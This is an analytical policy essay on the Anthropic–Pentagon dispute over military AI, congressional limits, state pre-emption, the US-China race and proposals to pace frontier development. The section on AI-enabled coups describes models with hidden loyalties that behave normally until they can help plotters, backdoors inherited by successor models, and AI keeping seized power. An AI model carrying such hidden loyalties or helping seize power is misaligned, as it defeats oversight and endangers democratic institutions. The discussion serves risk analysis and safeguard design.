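However, voters have less control over military AI than this argument suggests. They did not elect Hegseth, and the Constitution bars Trump from running again. Voters also cannot judge uses of AI that the government keeps secret. Under an "any lawful use" standard, the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and classified operations seldom come before a judge. Officials still answer to what Bovens calls forums, above all Congress, but these forums often learn what happened late or not at all.

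The argument also does not justify everything the Pentagon did. If elected leaders should decide how the military fights, they are entitled to end a contract whose terms they dislike and hire another supplier, but they do not need to brand the first supplier a security risk or tell other companies to shun it. This distinction makes Lin's ruling and the Washington ruling easier to reconcile, because Lin blocked the measures that went furthest beyond the Pentagon's own purchases. The two rulings still conflict on whether the government was retaliating.

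### The case for letting a company refuse

Anthropic declined to sell its own product for building autonomous weapons, but it did not claim a power to stop the Pentagon from building them, and the Pentagon remained free to use another company's product. People and companies in a free society can generally choose what work they do. A government that could force them to do anything legal would have a power that democracies have usually reserved for emergencies.

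A developer also knows things about its product that the customer does not. An engine manufacturer that tells an air force its engine will fail above a certain temperature is not interfering with the chain of command. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly a warning of this kind. A language model can misidentify a target or follow misleading instructions hidden in the data it receives, and its developer may be the first to know how often this happens. The Pentagon can test the model too, but it would be unwise to punish the people most likely to warn it about these failures.

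The case for surveillance limits depends more on gaps in the law. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Government agencies can still buy similar data from commercial brokers without one. Until recently, this gap mattered less because no agency had enough analysts to combine billions of such records into a profile of every American. Amodei pointed out that AI could do this automatically. A use can therefore be lawful because legislators never expected it to be possible. Both of Anthropic's bans also concern tools that would help a government trying to keep power illegitimately.

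The weakness of this position is that a company answers to hardly anyone for the limits it chooses, and can drop them whenever it likes. Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for national security customers. A contractual ban protects the public only while the company wants to keep it and has the bargaining power to insist on it. A company's power to refuse is also greater when there are very few suppliers. If only one company made a model capable of a vital task, its terms of service would amount to national policy, and the argument that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere would fail.

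A company's right to refuse is easiest to defend when other suppliers exist, but refusing is then also least likely to prevent the use the company objects to.

### The case for Congress

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". Congress could use this power to limit military AI by statute, so that Anthropic and Hegseth would not be deciding how much freedom to give themselves. A statute would bind every supplier, so the Pentagon could not escape a limit by changing contractors. It would also bind future presidents until Congress changed it, and legislators would have to defend their votes in public.

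There is a wartime precedent for preferring Congress to the president. In 1952, when a strike threatened to stop steel production during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills, arguing that the army needed the steel. The Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress to do this. The case concerned the seizure of private property, not the purchase of software, so it does not decide the Anthropic dispute. But the justices rejected the idea that military need alone entitles a president to make the rules.

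*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged legislators to use the annual defence bill to set limits on military AI. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year since 1961, which makes the bill one of the few dependable ways to legislate on the subject.

Despite its weaknesses, Congress has a better claim than a company to set limits on military AI, and unlike the executive, it would not be regulating itself. It moves slowly, and a statute can stay unchanged for decades while AI models change several times a year. Members also depend on the Pentagon for much of their information, and many represent places where defence contractors employ a lot of people. The rules they write can be bad or vague.

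### What Congress has drafted

Congress had begun to legislate on military AI before the dispute. According to LawAI, a research institute, the defence act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI and a framework for assessing AI models, and addressed waivers of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. That policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and it has never clearly defined "appropriate".

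In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a fuller set of rules into its defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rules largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and include much of another by Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

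The committee's bill would require that operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and stop it. The weapon would need a way to return to manual control and would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

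The committee also supported wider military use of AI. In its bill, it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous systems and permits a new military command for them. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary lists that command among its steps to "adopt the future of warfare".

Kelly's contribution shows how much such rules can depend on small qualifications. He added a provision to the defence bill to keep people in charge of lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. His own bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, introduced in the Senate on 4 June, defines "ultimate human responsibility" as a commander's or operator's ability to understand the situation in which a weapon operates, supervise or stop the weapon, and make sure that its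 use is legal.

The bill's main safeguard is testing before use. The Pentagon could not field a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human supervision until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, its chief weapons tester, certified that the weapon met these requirements. Independent specialists would first try to jam and deceive it, and it would have to be tested again after a significant software update. Operators could report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal, and Congress's defence committees would receive classified briefings on incidents at least twice a year. The bill would therefore give legislators the information they need to question the Pentagon, although voters would not see most of it.

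Several phrases weaken these duties. Commanders must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it or take manual control only "when appropriate given system design". The designer of a weapon meant to work beyond radio range could argue that supervision is not appropriate for it. All the design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". Kelly's bill also defines the use of force as kinetic, meaning physical, so the duty to keep people responsible for force would not cover a cyber attack, even one that shut down a hospital.

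Kelly's approach to autonomous weapons meets part of Anthropic's objection. Anthropic would not supply models for such weapons because it thought them unreliable. Kelly would let the Pentagon field the weapons once somebody had shown that they worked. That depends on a strong testing office, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

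Congress has so far done less about surveillance than about the other use Anthropic bans, even though the gap in the law on surveillance is easier to see. Kelly's bill contains no rule on surveillance, and the committee's text protects Americans from it less specifically than other Democratic senators' proposals would.

The bill has also moved slowly. The Senate committee approved it by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. On 14 July the full Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, as LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records, but the motion needed 60 votes and failed. The House Armed Services Committee took a different approach, with one section on deploying AI models quickly and another requiring the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous systems. This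 leaves the executive to write the limits, the arrangement Kelly and his colleagues wanted to change.

On 8 December the House committee released what it called the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which includes sections on autonomy requirements for unmanned ships and on the management of the testing office. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* reports that the Senate published its own version the same day and that the two still differed. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including money to keep the government open. The June rules will bind the Pentagon only if they remain in the text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

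### Google and Project Maven

The military had already found a replacement for one reluctant AI supplier, Google. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage automatically, because its analysts could not watch all the video they were collecting. Google supplied some of the software. When its staff found out, about 4,000 signed a letter asking the company to leave "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Days later it published AI principles, including a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

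Project Maven continued after Google left. Palantir took over much of the work, and by 2025 the limit on its Maven contract had risen to about $1.3 billion. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven had used Claude during the American campaign against Iran. Claude's developer, Anthropic, would soon become the best-known example of a company that said no to the military.

Google's withdrawal did not stop the project, but it may have influenced the Pentagon's rules. An advisory board began drafting ethical principles for military AI in the months after the protest, and the Pentagon adopted them in 2020. Among other things, they require that people remain responsible for AI and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nobody can say whether the Pentagon would have adopted them without the protest.

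Google removed the pledge from its principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, cited global competition in a post announcing the change and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". Google had moved from refusing military work to a version of the replacement argument in less than seven years, and no legislator had voted on the pledge or its removal. In December 2025 Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI service for its staff.

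### Who took Anthropic's place?

The Pentagon had no difficulty finding companies to accept its terms in 2026.

| Company | When it agreed | Main terms, as announced or reported |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | By 23 February, before Anthropic refused | All lawful uses on classified networks |
| OpenAI | 27 February, amended in early March | All lawful purposes, with written limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
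| Google | Late April | Any lawful government purpose, with a statement of uses the parties do not intend and no right of veto |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and others | May | Lawful operational use on classified networks |

OpenAI announced its agreement on the evening of 27 February, the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Altman said that the Pentagon had accepted OpenAI's own bans on mass domestic surveillance and on autonomous weapons without human responsibility. The published wording was weaker. It barred the Pentagon from using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law or Pentagon policy required human control, and that policy allows some autonomous weapons. OpenAI said that the contract fixed the rules as they stood at signing, and that the models would run only in the cloud, behind OpenAI's safeguards, and not on the weapons.

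After heavy criticism, including from its own staff, OpenAI renegotiated the surveillance terms within days. The new wording barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought data, and required a separate agreement for intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. Altman admitted that the first announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI's new surveillance limit was close to the one for which the Pentagon had punished Anthropic, so the Pentagon may have objected less to the limit itself than to a supplier that insisted on deciding what it meant.

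Google's reported terms gave it less control. The contract states that the parties do not intend the models for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it also states that Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions, so if the Pentagon used the models for these purposes anyway, Google could complain but would have little to enforce.

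The episode strongly supports the premise that somebody else will step in. The replacement took one day to announce and at most a few months to spread across the industry. Changing the software took longer, so the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, and a refusal can still cause a delay during that period. This was an unusually easy case for the argument, because competing models already existed and the customer wanted to buy them. It provides little evidence about whether rivals would reach new capabilities sooner if a developer stopped its research.

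The evidence that refusing made things worse is much weaker. If Anthropic had accepted "any lawful use", the Pentagon would have had the same freedom with Claude that it obtained with Grok, xAI's model. OpenAI might then have had less reason to promise its own limits, and its critics could not have cited a competitor's example. The dispute also gave senators a concrete case to point to in June, though some of them had worked on military AI for years. But Anthropic lost whatever influence it had as a supplier, and soldiers may now rely on models whose developers know or say less about how those models fail.

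Anthropic's refusal mostly hurt Anthropic, as the replacement argument would predict, but a loss to a company is not the same as harm to the world. The refusal changed what the public knew and what a competitor promised, while the Pentagon kept nearly all the freedom it had asked for. A company deciding whether to refuse next time will have to consider the Washington ruling as well as its competitors. A law with the same two limits would apply to Claude, Grok and Gemini alike, and no company would have to risk its business to defend those limits.

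## Does racing for a democratic lead weaken democracy at home?

Politicians and companies have used the race with China to resist rules that would make American AI developers more accountable, and they have sometimes succeeded. In May 2026 President Trump postponed a government review of new models because he thought it would endanger the American lead. Congress, however, has repeatedly declined to override state AI laws. A more serious, longer-term danger is that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials could let a small group seize power, even in the democracy that wins the race.

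### China as an argument against regulation

American companies were warning about Chinese competition years before ChatGPT. In 2018, senators called Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, to testify about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had misused Facebook users' data. He told them that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. A year earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

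In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings about China mattered.

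OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on AI policy. It used the rivalry to argue for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. But whether AI companies have to pay for the novels they train on has little to do with which country first builds a dangerous system.

Companies also cite the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants the government to keep advanced chips from China, while Nvidia, which sells them, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Either might be right, but a legislator who wants to beat China still has to find out which policy would help. Transformer accepts that some people who make these arguments believe them. It also discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

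### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so California and New York have written the most detailed American rules for frontier developers. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Unlike pre-emption, in which federal law replaces state law, a moratorium suspends the states' powers without requiring Congress to set a federal standard, as the Center for American Progress (2025) explains.

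Senators tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal money for broadband, and some then proposed shortening it to five years. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because some supporters, including Ted Cruz, its main sponsor, voted with the majority once they knew they had lost.

Supporters of an override tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defence bill. In November Trump demanded one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", according to WLF (2026), a legal foundation that favours free markets. Otherwise, he wrote, China would easily catch up. Negotiators had dropped the override from the bill by early December, when Trump announced that he would sign an executive order instead, according to Courier Newsroom.

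Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. It described the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. States whose laws the administration considered "onerous" would lose access to some federal broadband money.

A president can challenge a state law in court and try to withhold money from the state, but he cannot repeal the law. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has consistently made this objection, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.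 EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law either.

States can still back down before a judge decides. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices and, EPIC said, removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had doubted the original law since he signed it, so federal pressure was probably not the only reason.

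Trump also cited the race with China as a reason not to sign an order his own White House had planned. On 21 May 2026 he was due to sign an order that would have created a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release. The White House cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg, Musk and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

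The White House released a version of the order on 2 June, after a short delay, and an elected president is entitled to change his mind. But two of the people who reached him privately ran companies that build the kind of models the government proposed to review, and Fortune (2026) credited technology billionaires with persuading him to back off. Most people exposed to the risk had no comparable access.

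### What Congress might do next

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would create federal AI rules and override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

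The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with other members in July, would require large developers to publish information about risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. States could not impose new duties on developers in those three areas. States could still regulate the companies and people that use AI, protect children, apply general laws and set conditions for their own purchases. Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

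Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force. The Clean Air Act already works in a similar way.

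If federal law set only a minimum standard, Congress could not use a weak law to override a stronger state one. But companies would not get the single set of rules they want, and someone would have to decide which laws count as stronger. For example, California might demand faster incident reports while the federal government demanded more thorough ones. The Democrats take over in January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state laws to persist, although a federal standard is possible. Any such bill would also need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

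### Would fifty sets of rules slow American companies?

Supporters of one national standard have a reasonable case that does not depend on China. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a large state with strict rules can in effect regulate everybody. A Texan who dislikes California's rules cannot vote out California's legislature. Large companies can afford lawyers to help them follow different laws in every state, but small competitors may not. Thierer's *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* cites *1,000 AI Bills*, a 2025 article he wrote with the law scholar Kevin Frazier. Most bills never become law, but companies still have to track them.

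The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, studied how Congress had dealt with differing state laws on earlier technologies. It found that such differences alone do not usually justify federal pre-emption. The industry must also have a truly national market, in which the savings from uniform rules outweigh the benefits of local choice. Congress rarely takes over a whole policy area, and it has often acted quickly when states went too far.

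Frontier models are probably sold in the kind of national market Carnegie describes. But the main state laws on frontier safety conflict very little, because New York brought its law close to California's. A company that complies with one has done much of the work of complying with the other. The patchwork of state laws is a larger problem for companies that use AI to screen job applicants or set insurance prices, and their paperwork has little effect on whether America or China builds the most capable model.

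Supporters would need to show that state rules slow frontier research enough to matter. The companies already write safety reports, and the cost of sending a few more to state officials is tiny compared with what they spend on computing. A state ban on large training runs could slow the companies considerably, but no state has passed one, and Congress could override such a ban without removing the duty to report accidents.

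### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge who studies AI risk, challenges the idea of the race in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He accepts that the United States and China compete, but doubts that both are racing to build superintelligence first in the belief that the winner will dominate the world permanently.

That belief assumes that AI can speed up AI research and that, beyond some point, the leader can keep or widen its lead indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes these assumptions from Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper. He considers it plausible that AI will reach such a point. But a race needs at least two competitors, and he found little evidence that the Chinese government had joined this one. He concluded that the story of this race is "almost entirely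 constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a passage that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also quotes.

China's published plans support him. Its AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its national strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It focuses on spreading AI through the economy and coping with an ageing population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not gathered the country's scarce chips into one project, which it would probably have to do to compete seriously for superintelligence.

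The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race either. It has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further than Ó hÉigeartaigh and argue that the race would not be worth running even if it existed.

Talk of a race can help start one. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. American officials who want China to be more careful may, by talking of a race, be weakening the Chinese officials and scientists most likely to agree with them.

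The best evidence of real competition comes from Chinese companies. Amadori and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive has said AGI is now the company's primary objective, and the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai have similar ambitions. Chinese developers distil American models, train on American chips abroad and have matched a leading American model at some cyber attacks within about four months. The Chinese army buys commercial AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, themselves write in The Wire China that competition and rivalry are inevitable for now.

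Some of Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence may also soon be out of date. Since he published the paper, METR has found that AI is probably already speeding up research at Anthropic considerably. Chinese leaders can read METR's findings too, and may decide that they have to join the race. They could already have a secret programme, although it would need many chips that China does not have to spare.

If American developers paused for ten years, Chinese companies would probably overtake them just by trying to build better products, even if China were not racing. Competition is therefore a good reason to protect American models from theft and to plan for what happens after a pause. It is a much weaker reason to oppose audits or incident reports, which would delay American companies by only days or weeks.

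### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Anthropic and others want democracies to build the most powerful AI first so that a dictator does not control it. But someone at home could then take control of it. Katzke and Futerman list the undermining of liberal democracy as one of the three main dangers of a race to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* warns that one corrupt official, a coup or a sophisticated hack could turn the United States into a "techno-autocracy".

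People who try to seize power have always needed help from others, who sometimes refuse. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and citizens got in their way. Enough legislators reached the chamber to vote against the decree, and Yoon lifted it within hours.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought explain how AI could remove this obstacle in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire. AI systems could carry out orders that civil servants would delay or leak to a journalist, and do the work of engineers who might notice what a project was for. The plotters would then need only a few human accomplices,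 or possibly none.

Davidson and his colleagues identify three conditions that would make such a coup easier. One is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. A president could replace officials who have sworn to uphold the constitution with AI systems trained to obey the president. The head of an AI company could likewise replace its staff with AI, leaving nobody inside who might object.

Another risk is hidden loyalty. A few engineers, their chief executive or a foreign spy could train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help them take power. If the armed forces then used that model in thousands of weapons, the plotters could control the weapons without commanding any troops. A model that helps to build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that standard safety training can fail to remove behaviour deliberately hidden in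 a model, so ordinary testing might not be enough.

The remaining condition is exclusive access. If a few people had much stronger AI than everyone else, they could use it to plan a coup, break into military networks or design new weapons before anyone could respond. The danger is greatest if AI speeds up its own development, because a lead of a few months might then become very large.

Racing makes hidden loyalties and exclusive access more likely. A company or government that hides its research from China also hides it from most legislators, journalists and outside experts. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 that the government fund a project like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. A single project would put the strongest systems under one chain of command. Competition among American companies offers some protection, because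 a plotter at one company would face rivals with similar AI, but merging those companies to beat China would remove that protection.

### Could the safeguards work?

Davidson and his colleagues propose that developers train their models to refuse to help with coups, even for government customers. Auditors would check models for hidden loyalties, and better internal security would stop any one person from altering a model unnoticed. Several branches of government would have access to the strongest capabilities, and the armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers. Governments would set out in law which uses of AI are legitimate.

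The rule against helping with coups raises the question behind Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which is whether a developer's judgement should override an elected government's. A model that refuses an order it considers illegitimate may be doing this. In a constitutional crisis, each side is likely to accuse the other of attempting a coup. Legislators could reduce this problem by writing the rule themselves and having courts decide how it applies. But a model might have to act within minutes, long before a court could rule.

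Sharing powerful AI more widely also gives spies and criminals more chances to steal it. A legislature can limit this risk by having a few trusted experts use the system under supervision instead of getting its own copy. Auditing for hidden loyalties is harder, because no existing test reliably finds them all. The proposal to use several suppliers is valuable partly because it does not depend on such a test.

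There is good reason to doubt that a coup without soldiers will happen soon, because armies have few robots that could hold a city and governments buy new equipment slowly. But a leader could benefit much earlier from AI that monitors opponents or replaces reluctant officials, and governments can buy software faster than tanks.

Plotters would also be taking an enormous risk, because they would have to give AI systems control of weapons while removing the people who might restrain those systems. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power it had seized. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but an attempt that went ahead could end with no human in control, which is worse for everyone else.

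Davidson and his colleagues describe how a coup could happen, but they do not offer a reliable way to calculate its probability. The safeguards they propose are still worth having because most also protect against theft, sabotage and accidents. Few would slow a company enough to make it lose the race.

### What voters say about speed and safety

American voters have consistently preferred safety to speed when pollsters asked them to choose.

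| Poll | People asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | About 1,000 Americans | A "careful controlled approach", or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI? | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach |
| Gallup and SCSP, April–May 2025 | More than 3,000 US adults | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed |
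| Gallup and SCSP, same survey | The same people | Is it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries? | Almost four in five said yes |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% wanted it as fast as possible |

The Gallup survey can be used to support either side, depending on which question is cited. A lobbyist could truthfully report that nearly four in five Americans want their country to lead in AI, and someone campaigning for regulation could report that four in five want safety rules even if they slow development. Many respondents must have agreed with both, wanting the United States to lead without giving up the rules to do so.

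The AI Policy Institute's question favoured caution by describing it as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people who feared China could choose it for that reason. Gallup's question made speed less attractive by linking it to weaker data security. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute also campaign for stronger rules on AI. Still, wording alone does not easily explain a majority of 80 per cent to 9.

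None of these questions tests the replacement argument directly. A pollster would have to ask whether the United States should slow down even if China probably would not. Some people who prefer safety in general might change their answer, and others might say that China's recklessness is no reason for the United States to be reckless too. For the question to be fair, the pollster would also have to tell respondents how likely China is to catch up, which experts dispute.

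The polls also predate the events of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold for automating research. Companies that want fewer rules may face opposition from Trump's own voters. Fortune reported in May that much of his movement favours AI regulation.

### Has anyone voted for the race?

Voters in a democracy elect representatives to make difficult decisions, so a policy can have democratic consent without a referendum. In 2024 the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which it said hindered innovation. Trump won and repealed the order on his first day in office. He can fairly claim that voters authorised him to regulate AI less than Biden did.

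It is much harder to claim that voters authorised a race to superintelligence. The platform did not tell them that companies might automate their own research within two years, or that the companies' leaders thought the result could be catastrophic. Congress has not voted on whether to build superintelligence. The Senate almost unanimously rejected a proposal to stop states from regulating AI when it considered the question separately from the rest of the budget.

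The 2026 elections gave voters another chance to decide. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz, had raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's policies. Most of the winners were on the Democratic side of Washington's argument over pre-emption. But Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so neither this result nor a Republican victory would have shown whether voters supported the race.

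Congress could seek clearer consent by holding public hearings on the companies' plans for self-improving AI and then voting on the conditions under which they may proceed. Supporters of the race would have to explain to voters what risk they were accepting and why. If they persuaded voters, the policy would be more legitimate than it is now.

People in other countries would still have no vote. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 37 per cent trusted the United States, 27 per cent trusted China, and 53 per cent trusted the European Union, which is not leading the race.

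## Can rivals be restrained together?

Rivals could restrain each other if each could check what the other was doing. For very large training runs, this would mostly mean counting chips and letting inspectors into data centres. The politics are harder. In September 2026 the heads of several leading American developers said they wanted to slow down, but antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree on how. President Trump does not want to give up the American lead, and the Chinese government dismissed the proposal as fearmongering.

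### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei proposed "pacing" the frontier, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities improve without halting development. A company can take the first of his three steps on its own by accepting embedded evaluators, but the other two require its rivals to participate.

In the second step, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify those governments' compliance. He did not insist on taking the steps in order.

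Amodei thinks the pause some campaigners wanted in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

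On 30 November he proposed a law that would include a waiting period. A developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models until 60 to 90 days after building it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period itself. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time these measures would gain (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). It estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. These are median results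 from a model with wide uncertainty, and the group wants a much longer slowdown.

Still, Anthropic held back a little on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He evidently believes that a long unilateral delay would make the world worse, but not that every such delay would.

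He was more explicit on 6 December, when he wrote that the American AI industry should not pause unless China did too. *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that he called the chances of China joining a global pause "very low" but added that "we should try". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he also required the pause to be verifiable. In January he had written that he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop.

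Amodei considers a looser outcome more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own developers and use security measures and export controls to slow China down, while the Chinese government limited AI because it threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. This would not require a treaty or much trust, but Chinese leaders would have to fear losing control of AI more than falling behind. Xi Jinping's warning in July is only weak evidence that they do.

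### What companies and governments said

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his September essay appeared. Musk called him "right". Altman told Fortune that rules and standards were "not at a place" that would justify further progress, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, also lists Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, as a supporter. Two days before the essay appeared, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia might sell fewer chips in a slowdown, had come out against slowing down.

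None of this was binding. A company can welcome a general slowdown and give up nothing while it waits for the others to start, and each of these men had just been told that his competitors might slow down too. If they were sincere, they see the race as an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

Trump said the United States was leading China, that he wanted "to keep it that way", and that "whoever wins AI, wins". But his administration has since moved some way towards the plan. During a state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei also notes that the administration's Accord on Super Intelligence advocates measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

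Beijing said the calls for a slowdown came from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance and serve "no one's interests". The Chinese government had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world in his essay, and he wants the United States to keep its chip controls while it negotiates.

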